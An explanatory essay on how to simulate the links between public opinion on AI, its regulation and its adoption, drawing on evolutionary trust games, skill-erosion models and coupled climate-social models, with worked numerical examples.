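Surveys show that AI use is growing while approval stays flat or falls. This may seem surprising, because people who dislike AI can stop using a chatbot immediately, without waiting the years it can take to change an AI law.

A simulation needs separate variables for trust, approval and use. Trust is the expectation that an AI system, or the company behind it, will do what it should. Approval is a favourable attitude to AI, and use is behaviour. A nurse may trust a hospital's AI system to catch dosing errors, disapprove of it because managers cut staff when they introduced it, and use it on every shift because the job requires it.

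### Why people use what they dislike

When a hospital decides to use AI, a nurse's disapproval can affect a vote or a union meeting but not the number of users. Habit can also keep people using an AI system they have come to resent, because leaving it takes time and effort once they have organised their work around it.

Competition can keep people using AI even when nobody orders them to. Suppose 1,000 freelance illustrators compete for the same work, and AI saves each user $50 a week. The extra images push prices down, and once all 1,000 use AI, each loses $80 a week in fees. Each illustrator is then $30 a week worse off than if none of them had used it. But if only one illustrator stops, she loses the $50 saving and, assuming each user adds equally to the fall in prices, regains only 8 cents a week in fees.

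These illustrators can reasonably use AI every day and vote to restrict it, because they get the benefit of their own use while almost all the harm falls on other people. This could help explain why daily users in the University of Southern California survey wanted more regulation about as often as non-users did. In a simulation, disapproval may therefore reduce use mainly by changing the rules, and much less by changing personal choices.

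### The standard model of adoption

The marketing researcher Frank Bass published the standard model of how new products spread in 1969. If *F* is the share of eventual users who have already adopted a product, it grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

Here *p* is the effect of advertising and other outside influences, and *q* is the effect of people who already use the product. With *p* at 0.03 and *q* at 0.38 per year, values typical of past consumer products, 33% of eventual users have adopted after five years and 81% after ten.

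Nobody in this model stops using the product, so a public that turned against AI could slow its spread but never reverse it. The model also treats someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month the same as a programmer who can't work without one. A modeller could add a quitting rate but would still need to explain why people quit.

### Games between users, companies and regulators

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how strategies spread in a population when people copy the strategies that do better. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, has used it with various colleagues to model AI governance. In the basic version, from *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), one user, one company and one regulator play each game.

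In the model, the user chooses whether to adopt an AI system, the company chooses whether to pay 0.5 to make it safe, and the regulator chooses whether to pay 0.5 to enforce the rules strictly. If the user adopts, the company and the regulator each gain 4. The regulator gains because the model assumes that regulators' budgets grow with the use of AI. The user gains 4 from a safe system and less from an unsafe one, which may even harm the user. A strict regulator fines an unsafe company 1.5 and pays a further 0.5 to do so.

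Players then compare their results with others in the same role. The probability that player A copies player B is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(*f*_B − *f*_A)))

where *f* is a player's average payoff and *β* is how strongly payoffs affect copying. If B earns 3.5 more than A, the probability is 59% with *β* at 0.1, the value in the team's simulations, and 97% with *β* at 1.

In this basic game, regulators always do better by being lax, because enforcement costs money and doesn't change their income. Larger fines don't help, because lax regulators never impose them. Companies then skip safety, and users either adopt unsafe AI because it is still slightly useful or refuse AI altogether.

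Alalawi and colleagues tried rewarding regulators for each unsafe company they caught. In some runs this produced endless cycles. Strict enforcement made companies safe, regulators then had nobody left to catch, so they stopped enforcing, and unsafe companies returned.

Enforcement lasted when users looked at regulators' records and adopted AI only if the regulator was doing its job. A lax regulator then loses its income. If all companies are already safe, enforcement pays when

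*b*_R × *x* > *c*_R

where *b*_R is the regulator's gain from adoption, *x* is the share of users who trust in this conditional way, and *c*_R is the cost of enforcement. With a gain of 4 and a cost of 0.5, 12.5% of users are enough. If enforcement costs 5, it doesn't pay even when every user is this careful, unless the government adds a large enough reward. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for the most advanced AI, because regulators need expensive computing hardware and compete with AI companies for experts.

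Users in the model know regulators' records, which is a strong assumption. In the German survey described earlier, even most people who were very interested in AI hadn't heard of the EU's planned rules.

### When commentators investigate

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators who tell users whether to adopt a system. Commentators can either pay to investigate, which makes their recommendation correct, or guess. They investigate companies in one version of the model and regulators in another.

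Suppose they investigate companies, all users follow their recommendations, and all regulators are lax. The paper defines the error probability inconsistently, once as the chance that a guess is wrong and once as the chance that it is right. Treating guesses as coin flips avoids the problem, because both chances are then one half. With adoption worth 4 to a company and safety costing 0.5, average earnings are:

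| Commentators who investigate | Safe system recommended | Safe company earns | Unsafe system recommended | Unsafe company earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.50 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 10% | 55% | 1.70 | 45% | 1.80 |
| 12.5% | 56.25% | 1.75 | 43.75% | 1.75 |
| 20% | 60% | 1.90 | 40% | 1.60 |
| 100% | 100% | 3.50 | 0% | 0 |

A company does better by developing safely when the share of commentators who investigate is greater than *c*_P/*b*_P, the cost of safety divided by the company's gain from adoption. Here the threshold is 0.5/4, or 12.5%. A fairly small number of good investigators can therefore replace enforcement in this model, as long as people listen to them.

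Commentators need an incentive to investigate. If they would otherwise guess by coin flip, investigating is worthwhile when it costs less than half the sum of the reputation gained by being right and the reputation lost by being wrong. The model probably overstates this incentive because its guessers are wrong half the time even when every company is safe. In that situation, real commentators could praise every system without looking and nearly always be right. Investigation might then decline until unsafe systems came back, much as enforcement did when regulators earned rewards for catching offenders.

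The payoffs also imply that a backlash against all AI would weaken companies' incentive to make it safe, because people who reject safe and unsafe systems alike give companies no reason to be safe. Suppose half of all users refuse every system, whatever commentators recommend. Companies still pay the full cost of safety but can win only half as many customers with it, so the share of investigators needed doubles to 25%. In the game without commentators, a general refusal also cuts regulators' income and makes them less likely to enforce the rules. This seems doubtful, since a government facing an angry public might well give its regulators more money.

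### Language models as players

Two of these studies also had language models play the games, with the payoffs written into their instructions. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* by Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o or Mistral Large played the user, the company and the regulator. When users couldn't see regulators' records, the theory usually predicted that they would adopt AI even though companies and regulators cut corners, but the users played by GPT-4o mostly refused to adopt it.

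In single-round games, letting users see regulators' records made GPT-4o's players more trusting and more likely to follow the rules, even when enforcement was expensive and the theory predicted failure. With Mistral Large, seeing the records led users to stop trusting AI and led companies and regulators to cut corners, even when enforcement was cheap and the theory predicted success.

Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the language models combine the payoffs with what they learned from text about real companies and regulators, but didn't test this. The players in the commentator game were closer to the theory in some respects. When the reputational reward was high enough, they investigated. The regulators among them mostly cut corners. Two language models can give opposite answers about the same rule, so neither is good evidence of what people would do.

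### Trust as checking less often

In the games so far, users decide only once whether to adopt AI. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), the same user and company meet ten times. The paper defines trust as checking less often, because checking takes time and effort. Some users always adopt AI and never check it, and some never adopt it. Others check every time and stop using a system that proves unsafe. Some check only a quarter of the time after three safe results in a row, and others give up on a system after three unsafe results and rarely look at it again.

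In the main example, a company earns 3.5 per round from a safe system. It earns 3.9 from an unsafe one if users never check, but only 0.39 if they check, because they then leave after the first of the ten rounds. If no users refuse AI outright, the company earns more from the unsafe system only when more than about 89% of users never check, so having about 11% who do is enough to protect the rest.

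When every company is safe, checking takes time and brings no benefit, so people copy those who don't check. Eventually so few people check that companies can profit from neglecting safety. In the simulations, companies stayed safe when checking cost little. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost 1, a quarter of what users gain from safe AI, users stopped checking, companies became unsafe, and users abandoned AI. A penalty for unsafe systems that exceeds the cost of safety can keep companies safe even if nobody checks.

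If opinion turns against AI in this model, safety becomes profitable when suspicious people start checking again, but not when they leave. Published audits and other easy ways to check should encourage people to check instead of leaving. The model may be too optimistic, though, because each company is either safe or unsafe for all ten rounds. A real company could be careful until its users relaxed and then release a less safe update.

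### How people stop checking

People may also stop checking because their colleagues have. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI system's answer, or check the answer first. They learn from experience how good the system is, but each colleague they see accepting answers unchecked makes it more tempting to do the same. Biswas calls this effect social proof and denotes its strength by *s*.

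With hard tasks and a poor AI system, raising *s* from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of tasks on which people checked the answer from 29% to 0.2%. In the model, social proof acts directly on what people do, so this is another way use can grow without people thinking better of the system. When people only shared their experiences of the system, their levels of trust became more alike but their average reliance on AI hardly changed.

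A simplified version of the model, in which everyone is identical, can have a tipping point, but in the full simulation, where people differ, checking declined smoothly. The population ended up in the same state whether it began with high or low trust. Checking should therefore recover if opinion turned against AI and accepting answers unchecked became less normal.

Biswas also compared ways to restore checking. With *s* at 0.3, people checked 4% of the time. Making checks easier raised this only to 12%, because colleagues' example still discouraged checking. Weakening social proof by 40% raised it to 17%. Showing people when their colleagues had checked raised it to 100%, but only because Biswas set this influence to be very strong.

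### When skills fade

People in Biswas's simulation keep the skill they need to check an answer even if they rarely use it, but real skills fade without practice. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which AI help improved people's results in mathematics and reading but could make their later work without AI worse. The experiments were too short to show whether the loss lasts.

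In their model, practice raises a person's skill, while reliance on AI lowers it. Working alone is worth more to a skilled person, but AI-assisted work is worth the same to everyone. People copy those who earn more, as in the trust games. A population can then settle into either of two stable states, with little AI use and high skill or with heavy AI use and low skill.

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, calculated how hard it is to give up AI after adopting it. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts adopts AI once AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. When everyone depends on AI, the value of AI-assisted work must fall below 0.32 before people go back to working unaided. Someone who gives up AI has almost no skill at first and earns little, so colleagues see no reason to follow, and the person often returns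 to AI before relearning much.

A backlash that could easily have prevented people from adopting AI may be far too weak to reverse adoption. A modeller can show this by representing social disapproval as a deduction from the value of AI. Suppose AI-assisted work is worth 1.1 and disapproval deducts 0.2, leaving 0.9. Experts then won't adopt AI. Once everyone depends on AI, the same disapproval changes nothing, and it would take a deduction of almost 0.8 to make people return to working without it.

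These thresholds depend on the model's assumptions. If people make 2% of their decisions at random, the population adopts AI at a value of about 0.82 and gives it up at about 0.48. Without random decisions, the threshold for giving AI up depends on how quickly people relearn skills but not on how quickly they lose them. Doubling the speed of relearning raises this threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. Retraining could therefore make it easier for a public that has turned against AI to stop using it.

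A temporary advantage can also have permanent effects. Lambiotte raised the value of AI from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and later returned it to 0.6. None of the simulated populations stayed dependent on AI after an increase lasting 15 units of time, but all of them did after one lasting 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the increase would have to last about four months to have this effect.

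Frigerio and colleagues found that lock-in is weaker when people stick with one way of working for longer. Those who work alone then keep their skills and remain worth copying. But the population can split into highly skilled people and people who depend on AI, even if its average skill is the same as in a population where everyone is moderately skilled. A ban on AI would harm the dependent group a great deal and the skilled group only a little, so opinion about a ban might divide in the same way.

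They also found that adoption is harder to reverse when AI produces more varied work. If AI-assisted work is all alike, it loses value as more people use AI, which limits adoption. Greater variety weakens that limit.

Both models of skill loss begin with experts who already have the skills. A student who has always used AI to write essays starts out with about as little skill as an expert who has come to depend on AI. In a simulation that covers a decade, the arrival of such workers could make a population dependent on AI even if nobody lost any skills.

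### Do people copy whatever pays?

The trust games and the models of skill loss mostly assume that people copy whoever does better. The route-finding experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues supports this assumption when people can see how well others have done. At work, though, people may see that a colleague who uses AI finishes early but never hear about the error that a client finds six months later. They would then copy the colleague's use of AI even if it led to worse results overall.

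Copying a successful person can also be a mistake. In the models of skill loss, a long-time AI user who copies a skilled colleague and starts working without AI earns only what their own diminished skill allows. Real people might realise this and keep using AI, which would make dependence even harder to reverse.

The assumption that agents copy their more successful peers seems least suitable for regulators. Alalawi and colleagues simulated 100 regulators who copied one another in this way, but the European Commission alone enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. A simulation of a real government would be better if its regulator had a budget, a legal mandate and politicians to answer to.

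Two tests suggest that the general results don't depend on the exact copying rule. Bashir and colleagues replaced copying with learning from one's own experience. Costly checking still led to unsafe AI and low adoption, but in the main runs the cost had to reach about 2 instead of 1, because people occasionally tried other strategies and so some checking continued. Lambiotte let people copy only those who earned more than they did. There were still two stable states, though the range of AI values that allowed both shrank from 0.24 to 0.20. Modellers can therefore have some confidence in the direction of these effects but much less in the thresholds.

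Researchers have measured few of the quantities that set those thresholds:

| Quantity | Basis for the value |
|---|---|
| How quickly unused skills fade | Earlier studies imply half-lives of weeks to months for cognitive skills |
| How quickly people relearn after depending on AI | Lambiotte assumes a rate |
| Influence of colleagues who don't check | Biswas tries values of *s* from 0 to 0.6 |
| Cost of checking an AI system | Bashir and colleagues try values from 0 to 2 |
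| Effect of payoffs on copying | The trust games assume a *β* of 0.1 |
| Costs of safety, enforcement and investigation | The trust games assume values for all three |

Companies could estimate some of these numbers from records of how their staff use AI. They could show randomly chosen teams how often colleagues check AI's answers and see whether those teams check more. To measure relearning, an employer could ask people who have relied on AI for a year to work without it for several weeks and track how quickly their work improves. The speed of relearning may be the most useful of these numbers for a simulation in which the public turns against AI late.

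## Joining opinion, regulation and adoption in one model

Modelling how governments respond to opinion requires a figure for opinion, and modelling how AI spreads requires a figure for how strict the law is. A coupled model calculates both figures itself, so opinion, the law and the use of AI can each change the others over time.

Climate research offers the fullest precedent. Most climate projections assume a fixed path of greenhouse gas emissions and calculate the resulting warming, although emissions depend partly on how people respond to that warming. *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) presents a model that calculates the emissions as well.

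### How the climate-social model works

The model has six components: cognition, opinion, adoption, policy, emissions and climate. Each simulated year, it turns emissions into a global temperature and adds random variation to get the weather people experience. People may take unusual warmth as evidence of climate change. They support climate policy, oppose it or are neutral, and they move between these groups because of what they notice and whom they mix with. The balance between the groups raises or lowers a carbon price. That price and people's climate-friendly behaviour determine emissions, which affect the next year's temperature.

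The paper reports eight feedbacks but describes seven kinds. The count is imprecise because social conformity and falling costs each operate in two places.

- **Social conformity:** people drift towards the opinions and habits common around them.
- **Perception:** people who notice warming may become more supportive of climate policy.
- **Political interest:** a policy creates industries that lobby for more of it, or provokes existing industries to lobby against it.
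- **Credibility:** supporters who change their own behaviour persuade others more easily.
- **Expressive force of law:** a new law signals what society approves of, which can shift opinion further.
- **Falling costs:** clean technology gets cheaper as more people use it.
- **Temperature and emissions:** warming damages the economy, which slightly reduces emissions.

Two further settings can hold change back. "Status quo bias" is the size of the majority that political institutions need before they act. "Shifting baselines" means people compare today's weather with the past eight years instead of with a fixed point in the past. In one set of runs, everyone ended up supporting climate policy when the baseline was fixed. When it shifted, ordinary cold spells kept seeming unusual, and opponents who gave extra weight to them stayed opposed. People might adjust to AI in a similar way if they compare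 each new system with last year's and forget what was normal in 2021.

### What the data could settle

Moore and colleagues ran the model 20,000 times, starting each run in 2013 and varying the values of nine parameters. They compared each run with what happened up to 2020 in nine rich countries, using the average carbon price and answers to a repeated Pew question about climate change. They gave more weight to parameter values that came closer to the record. They also used the effect of Sweden's carbon tax to narrow down two more parameters.

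The record fit better with slow movement between opinion groups and a small role for the weather. It provided little evidence about how politics responds to opinion. The data also match the model only roughly. Pew asked whether climate change was a major threat, a minor threat or no threat, and the model treats these answers as support for, neutrality toward and opposition to climate policy. Someone can see climate change as a major threat and still oppose a carbon tax, just as many people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe do not make it a political priority. The policy figures include only explicit carbon prices, so they omit measures such as a ban on coal plants.

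### 100,000 runs and five clusters

The team then ran the model 100,000 times from 2020 to 2100. It varied 22 parameters, of which the data had partly constrained 11. For the other 11, it mostly treated every value in a chosen range as equally likely. A computer grouped the runs by how policy and emissions developed, which produced five clusters:

| Cluster | Share of runs | Warming by 2091–2100 | What sets it apart |
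|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C | Few unusual parameter values |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C | Support spreads fast and technology works well |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C | Policy like the modal path, but costs stay high |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C | People get used to warming and politics responds slowly |
| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C | Opinion groups rarely mix and opposition lasts for decades |

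Warming is measured from the 1880–1910 average. Each figure uses the average emissions in its cluster, so individual runs can fall outside the range of 1.8 to 3.6 °C. The shares depend on the ranges the team chose for the unconstrained parameters, so 1.8% is not a reliable estimate of the real chance of "little and late".

The most important social parameters were how strongly people conform, how much they mix with people who disagree with them, whether they get used to warming, and how readily politics responds. The cost and effectiveness of clean technology also mattered. The modal path and "technical challenges" have much the same public opinion and carbon price, yet end 0.7 °C apart. A modeller of AI could likewise get public opinion and the law right but the outcome wrong if the law turned out to be ineffective.

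Personal behaviour mattered less than one might expect. Under some settings, supporters who changed their own habits set off a cascade that brought emissions to zero by 2100. Those settings were uncommon once the team had constrained the model with data, so a tipping point that a model can produce may still be unlikely.

### Criticisms and later work

In the podcast interview *Fran Moore on how to represent social change in climate models*, Moore said the team had "built a model to be tippy" because it was looking for tipping points. The model left out public backlash against carbon prices that rise too quickly. A model with many reinforcing feedbacks tends to produce accelerating change, so omitting this backlash probably makes the results too optimistic about climate policy. A model of society's response to AI could have the opposite bias if it included every reason for the public to demand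 restrictions but no backlash from people who lose a tool they rely on.

Moore also said in the interview that it isn't always desirable to calculate policy inside the model. A government comparing two laws wants to set each one and see what follows. The coupled version suits those who have to prepare for whatever governments do, such as a city planning flood defences or a school deciding how to teach without knowing whether AI rules will be strict.

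Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, object to looking for social tipping points at all, because changes that look sudden often build up over decades through many small events, and crediting the last one hides the rest. They add that even some physical systems have no single threshold. In some climate models, a major Atlantic current collapses in one run and survives in another under identical emissions. If a modeller reports that opinion "tips" at 62%, that threshold may therefore apply to only one run of one model.

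The feedback from law to opinion also has a weak basis. In a podcast from UVA Law (2022), the law professor Mike Livermore doubted that researchers could measure its strength, because the social changes that produce a law also change opinion directly. Moore agreed that a law might sometimes turn people against itself, and both mentioned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling on abortion rights, which became more controversial with time. As they discussed the model, it allows the effect to be zero but never negative.

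Later climate models have added some of what was missing. In *Climate change and opinion dynamics models*, a review that shares three authors with the 2022 model, Shin, Constantino and colleagues (2025) describe models in which strict policies provoke a backlash and others in which governments swing between two hostile camps, making investment in clean energy swing too. They also warn that modellers can turn the same idea into different equations and get different results. For example, two models can both list "social norms" as a feature, but if simulated people conform to the average view of the whole population, change is slow and tends towards consensus, while if they conform to their own group, the population can split.

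Wyse, Foxall and Tyson (2025), in *Tipping to Climate Action*, combine a committed minority with a very simple climate. If a share *r* of what people say favours climate action, emissions are

*E* = *r* × (emissions in the best scenario) + (1 − *r*) × (emissions in the worst scenario)

In this model, public opinion controls emissions directly rather than through a parliament. The team describes the model as a toy and chose most of its parameters so that opinion tips in about half the runs. The results therefore can't show how likely tipping is, but they suggest that its timing has a large effect on later temperatures.

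### A three-equation model for AI

An AI version can be small enough to work through by hand. Let *x* be the share of people who support restricting AI, *r* the strictness of the rules, from 0 (none) to 1 (no further growth allowed), and *a* the share of eventual users who have adopted AI. Each period, the new values are

*x*′ = *x* + *ka*(1 − *r*) − *d*(*x* − *b*)

*r*′ = *r* + *p* × max(0, *x* − 0.5) × (1 − *r*)

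*a*′ = *a* + *ga*(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

In the first equation, use of AI raises support for restriction, but by less when rules are strict. Support also fades back towards a baseline *b*, as concern does in the shock-and-decay model. In the second, the law tightens only while a majority supports restriction, and *p* measures how fast politicians respond. In the third, adoption spreads from existing users, and strict rules slow its spread.

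Suppose that at the start 40% support restriction, there are no rules, and adoption is 0.3, with *k* = 0.1, *d* = 0.3, *b* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.5. All these numbers are invented. The table compares a slow government with one that responds ten times as fast.

| Period | Support, *p* = 0.5 | Strictness | Adoption | Support, *p* = 5 | Strictness | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
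| 2 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Restriction first gains majority support in period 4, when adoption is already 0.76. The first rules arrive in period 5, when adoption is 0.85, so even a total freeze could only keep it at that level. The fast government ends up with rules three times as strict as the slow government's, but its adoption is only 4 points lower.

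Starting earlier helps more than legislating faster. If the fast government began to act as soon as support rose above its starting level of 40%, instead of waiting for a majority, adoption in period 10 would be 0.77. When a technology spreads faster than concern about it, the speed of lawmaking after a majority forms makes little difference to how many people use it.

How strongly AI use raises concern, *k*, determines when the majority forms:

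| *k* | First period with a majority | Adoption then | Adoption in period 10, *p* = 0.5 | Adoption in period 10, *p* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Never | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

A responsive government makes a big difference only when concern comes early.

Part of this result follows from how the equations are written. Adoption can't fall, so a late law can't reverse adoption that has already happened, and the model leaves out laws that make AI safer without reducing its use. Rules can't loosen either. In the fast run, support drops below half in period 11, much as demand for more regulation eases in the thermostatic model, but the rules stay at 0.89 permanently. A more realistic version would allow laws to be repealed and people to stop using AI.

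### Where the climate analogy breaks

Wyse and colleagues assume that opinion settles almost at once, because the climate changes so slowly by comparison. With AI, the technology may well change faster than opinion and law, so a modeller can't assume that the public has finished reacting to one system before the next one arrives. The three equations show how much the relative speeds matter. With *g* at 0.25, half its earlier value, restriction still gets its majority in period 4, but adoption has reached only 0.53 by then.

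AI also benefits the people who use it, while others bear much of the harm, as in the example of the illustrators. Someone who gives up flying, by contrast, makes a sacrifice that benefits everybody. This difference reverses one of the climate model's most helpful feedbacks, in which cheaper solar panels make it easier to cut emissions. As AI gets cheaper, it becomes harder to restrict because more people have something to lose. Copying the climate model's cost feedback without changing its effect on policy would make regulation look too easy.

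Everyone in a climate model's simulation shares one temperature, which scientists can measure, but AI has no equivalent single number. Lost jobs, fraud, medical discoveries and exam cheating all affect opinion, and, as Leicht argues about unemployment, people often can't tell what AI has caused. Using the term *ka* means assuming that concern follows use. Separate terms for harm that happens and harm that people attribute to AI would be better, since a company can reduce the second by hiding its records.

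In the 2022 climate model, the rest of the world follows the rich countries' climate policy after a delay. Moore lists strategic behaviour between countries among the things future versions should represent better. With AI, a rival might respond to one country's restrictions by speeding up, and politicians who expect that may refuse to act even when most voters want them to. In the equations, *p* would then fall as a rival got closer. Restrictions at home might also do little if people can use a foreign system over the internet.

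The last difference is that chatbots can talk to voters directly. Climate has no equivalent, although oil companies can pay for advertising. Suppose conversations with AI systems make people more relaxed about AI, so that the baseline falls from 0.4 to 0.4 − 0.1*a*. Until there are rules, this has exactly the same effect as cutting *k* from 0.1 to 0.07. The majority arrives in period 5 instead of 4, by which time adoption is 0.85. If chatbots made people more worried instead, the majority would arrive sooner. A modeller would need experiments on persuasion to choose between these two assumptions, because surveys of support can't separate the worry AI causes from any reassurance it provides.

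### A coupled model of AI and trust in science funding

*The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, 2026) models a narrower case in which AI, public trust and an institution affect one another. A government agency funds research and relies on scientists to review each other's proposals. If scientists think the process has become political, they can refuse to review, flood the agency with proposals, or both. The agency responds by using AI to review proposals and paying human reviewers more. Members of the public accept AI review, reject it or go to court. As in the trust games, people copy those who do better.

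In the main run, scientists keep reviewing but all of them flood the agency, which raises the load from 1 to 2.5. Human reviewers can handle a load of 1. AI at full use would add 0.7, but the agency can use it only up to 85%, so total capacity is 1 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 1.595. The load is therefore about 1.57 times capacity. Meanwhile, almost everyone rejects AI review, and trust in the agency falls to zero.

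Ray then doubled the rate at which public acceptance rebuilds trust in AI review, as might happen if the agency consulted people and explained its decisions. Trust recovered completely, but the backlog did not change. In a third run, with a more political process and a smaller career penalty for refusing, every scientist stopped reviewing, and the load rose to about 24 times capacity. Trust and the ability to do the work can therefore fail separately, and a simulation with only one variable for how well AI regulation is going cannot show which has failed.

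Chance also affected the outcome. Ray ran 100 simulations from the same starting point, each with 400 scientists and 400 members of the public. Trust recovered in 38 and collapsed in 62, and none cleared the backlog. With a coarser way of adding randomness, about half the agencies seemed to recover fully, so the results depended on a programming choice that most readers would never notice.

The model leaves out most of what a simulation of society's response to AI would need. The process stays equally political throughout a run, so public anger can't make it less political. There are no elections and no legislature, and the agency responds to its backlog rather than to voters. In the main run, the public rejects AI review almost unanimously, but the agency goes on using as much AI as it can. Only lawsuits can force it to cut back, and by then hardly anyone is suing. In a version where lost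 trust directly limits AI use, use falls from 85% to about 61%, so leaving out this limit affects the result. AI doesn't improve during a run, and a single number represents its accuracy, bias and every other aspect of its quality. Ray hasn't fitted the model to data and doesn't present it as a forecast. There is little data to fit it to yet, because the two main American science agencies currently prohibit AI in peer review.

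### Finding out which assumptions matter

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's results change when the modeller changes its inputs. The simplest method is to change one input at a time, but this can miss how inputs interact. In the three-equation model, raising *p* from 0.5 to 5 lowers adoption in period 10 by about 4 points, and raising *k* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers it by about 1. Raising both lowers it by 18 points, compared with about 5 or 6 from adding the separate effects. The combined effect is larger because a fast government is far more effective when the majority forms early.

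For this reason, larger models vary all their parameters at once. Moore and colleagues used their 100,000 runs to train a random forest, a set of decision trees that predict a run's result from its parameters. Each tree splits the runs by one parameter at a time, for example by whether status quo bias is high. The parameters that separate the runs best tend to appear near the top, so those near the top of many trees matter most. Ray did something similar with 5,000 combinations. The parameters that best predicted the outcome included how political the process was, how many scientists resisted at the start, and how fast acceptance rebuilt trust.

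Such rankings depend on the range the modeller allows each parameter. If *k* can vary tenfold and *p* by only a tenth, *k* will look more important whether or not it is. Sensitivity analysis is best for deciding what to measure next, but it can't show that the model contains the right parts.

### Why different parameters fit the same short record

Suppose two modellers have three annual surveys of support for restricting AI, and no law has passed. One thinks concern fades and uses the values above, *k* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.3. The other thinks concern never fades and uses *k* = 0.08 and *d* = 0. Both start at 40% and use the same figures for adoption.

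| Period | Support if concern fades | Support if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 42.4% |
| 2 | 46.2% | 45.6% |
| 3 | 49.6% | 49.8% |
| 10, if there is still no law | 69.4% | 98.7% |

In the first three periods the two versions are never more than 0.6 points apart, well within the sampling error of an ordinary poll. By period 10 they differ by 29 points. (The second version would pass 100% a period later, since nothing in the equation stops it, which is a good reason to distrust it but not one that the surveys could supply.)

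Statisticians call a parameter unidentifiable when the data can't determine its value. The record up to period 4 gives no information about the speed of lawmaking, *p*, because the equation multiplies *p* by zero until restriction has a majority. The record would look the same with a *p* of 0.5, 5 or 500. The modeller would have to estimate *p* from other evidence, perhaps how fast the same legislature responded to an earlier technology.

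Public opinion on climate change moved slowly between 2013 and 2020. That could be because people rarely mixed with those who disagreed, were hard to persuade, or got used to the weather. Moore and colleagues found that their climate model could fit the data with different combinations of these explanations, and they kept all the plausible combinations, weighted by how well they fitted. A model of society's response to AI should do the same, because a single best-fitting run would hide the 29-point disagreement in the table.

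More kinds of data can help distinguish two versions of the model that predict the same national support, because their predictions may differ for young adults or for what people did after a particular accident. Panel surveys would show whether the same individuals stayed worried, which is directly relevant to *d*.

### Testing a coupled model on past years

A modeller can start a model in the past and check whether it reproduces what happened next. To test their model on data it had not been fitted to, Moore and colleagues removed each year from 2014 to 2020 in turn, refitted the model to the other years, and predicted the missing year. The typical error was $2.50 for the carbon price and 5.4 percentage points for the share of people who were neutral or opposed.

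Whether 5.4 points is good depends on how much opinion usually changes in a year. Predicting a missing year is also easier than predicting the future, because for most of the missing years the model had data from later years. Seven years is less than a tenth of the 80 that the model then simulates.

Some later climate models draw on much more data. *An overview of FRIDA v2.1* (Schoenberg, Blanz and colleagues, 2025) describes a global model that joins climate and human activity throughout. *Towards a fully coupled Integrated Climate Assessment Model* reports that the team calibrated an early version against data going back to 1980, and according to WorldTrans' *Frequently asked questions*, 158 data series now help constrain the parameters. Nobody can assemble a comparable record of public reactions to chatbots.

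A fair way to test the model on AI would be to fit it to data up to 2024 and then predict 2025 and 2026 without further adjustment. On Gallup's question about whether AI does more harm or good, a forecast of no change from 2024 would have been exactly right for 2025 and 8 points too low for 2026. The test should also cover predictions of adoption and new laws, because errors in one part of the model can cancel errors in another.

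It would help to run this test in two versions. In the first, the modeller supplies the events that actually happened, such as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, and checks whether the simulated public reacts as the real one did. In the second, the model has to generate its own events. A model that passes the first version but fails the second may represent people's reactions reasonably well and only fail to predict accidents. It could still be useful for estimating how the public would react if something went wrong.

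A modeller who starts in December 2026 already knows the results for both years, so it would be a stricter test to publish predictions for 2027 now, with the code and the chosen parameter ranges.

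## Who plays the public: role-players, forecasters and language models

A modeller who has no equation for how the public reacts can use people or language models instead. Players in an exercise can decide how citizens behave, forecasters can estimate how likely a government is to respond in a given way, and language models can answer survey questions as invented citizens. Each can handle events that no equation covers, such as a strike at an AI company. But the simulated public then reflects the assumptions about people that the players and forecasters hold or that are built into the language models, and those assumptions are harder to inspect than a parameter.

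### Role-play exercises

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build what its designers call radically transformative AI. Teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the three senior facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Structured interviews with them produced twelve recurring storylines, including widespread espionage, slow government policy and blocs that form along national lines.

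No team plays the public, and voters appear in only one of the twelve storylines. American elections disrupted long-term strategy on catastrophic risk, while China was generally more consistent. The facilitators noticed that even American participants struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. An election in the game may therefore change policy less than a real one would.

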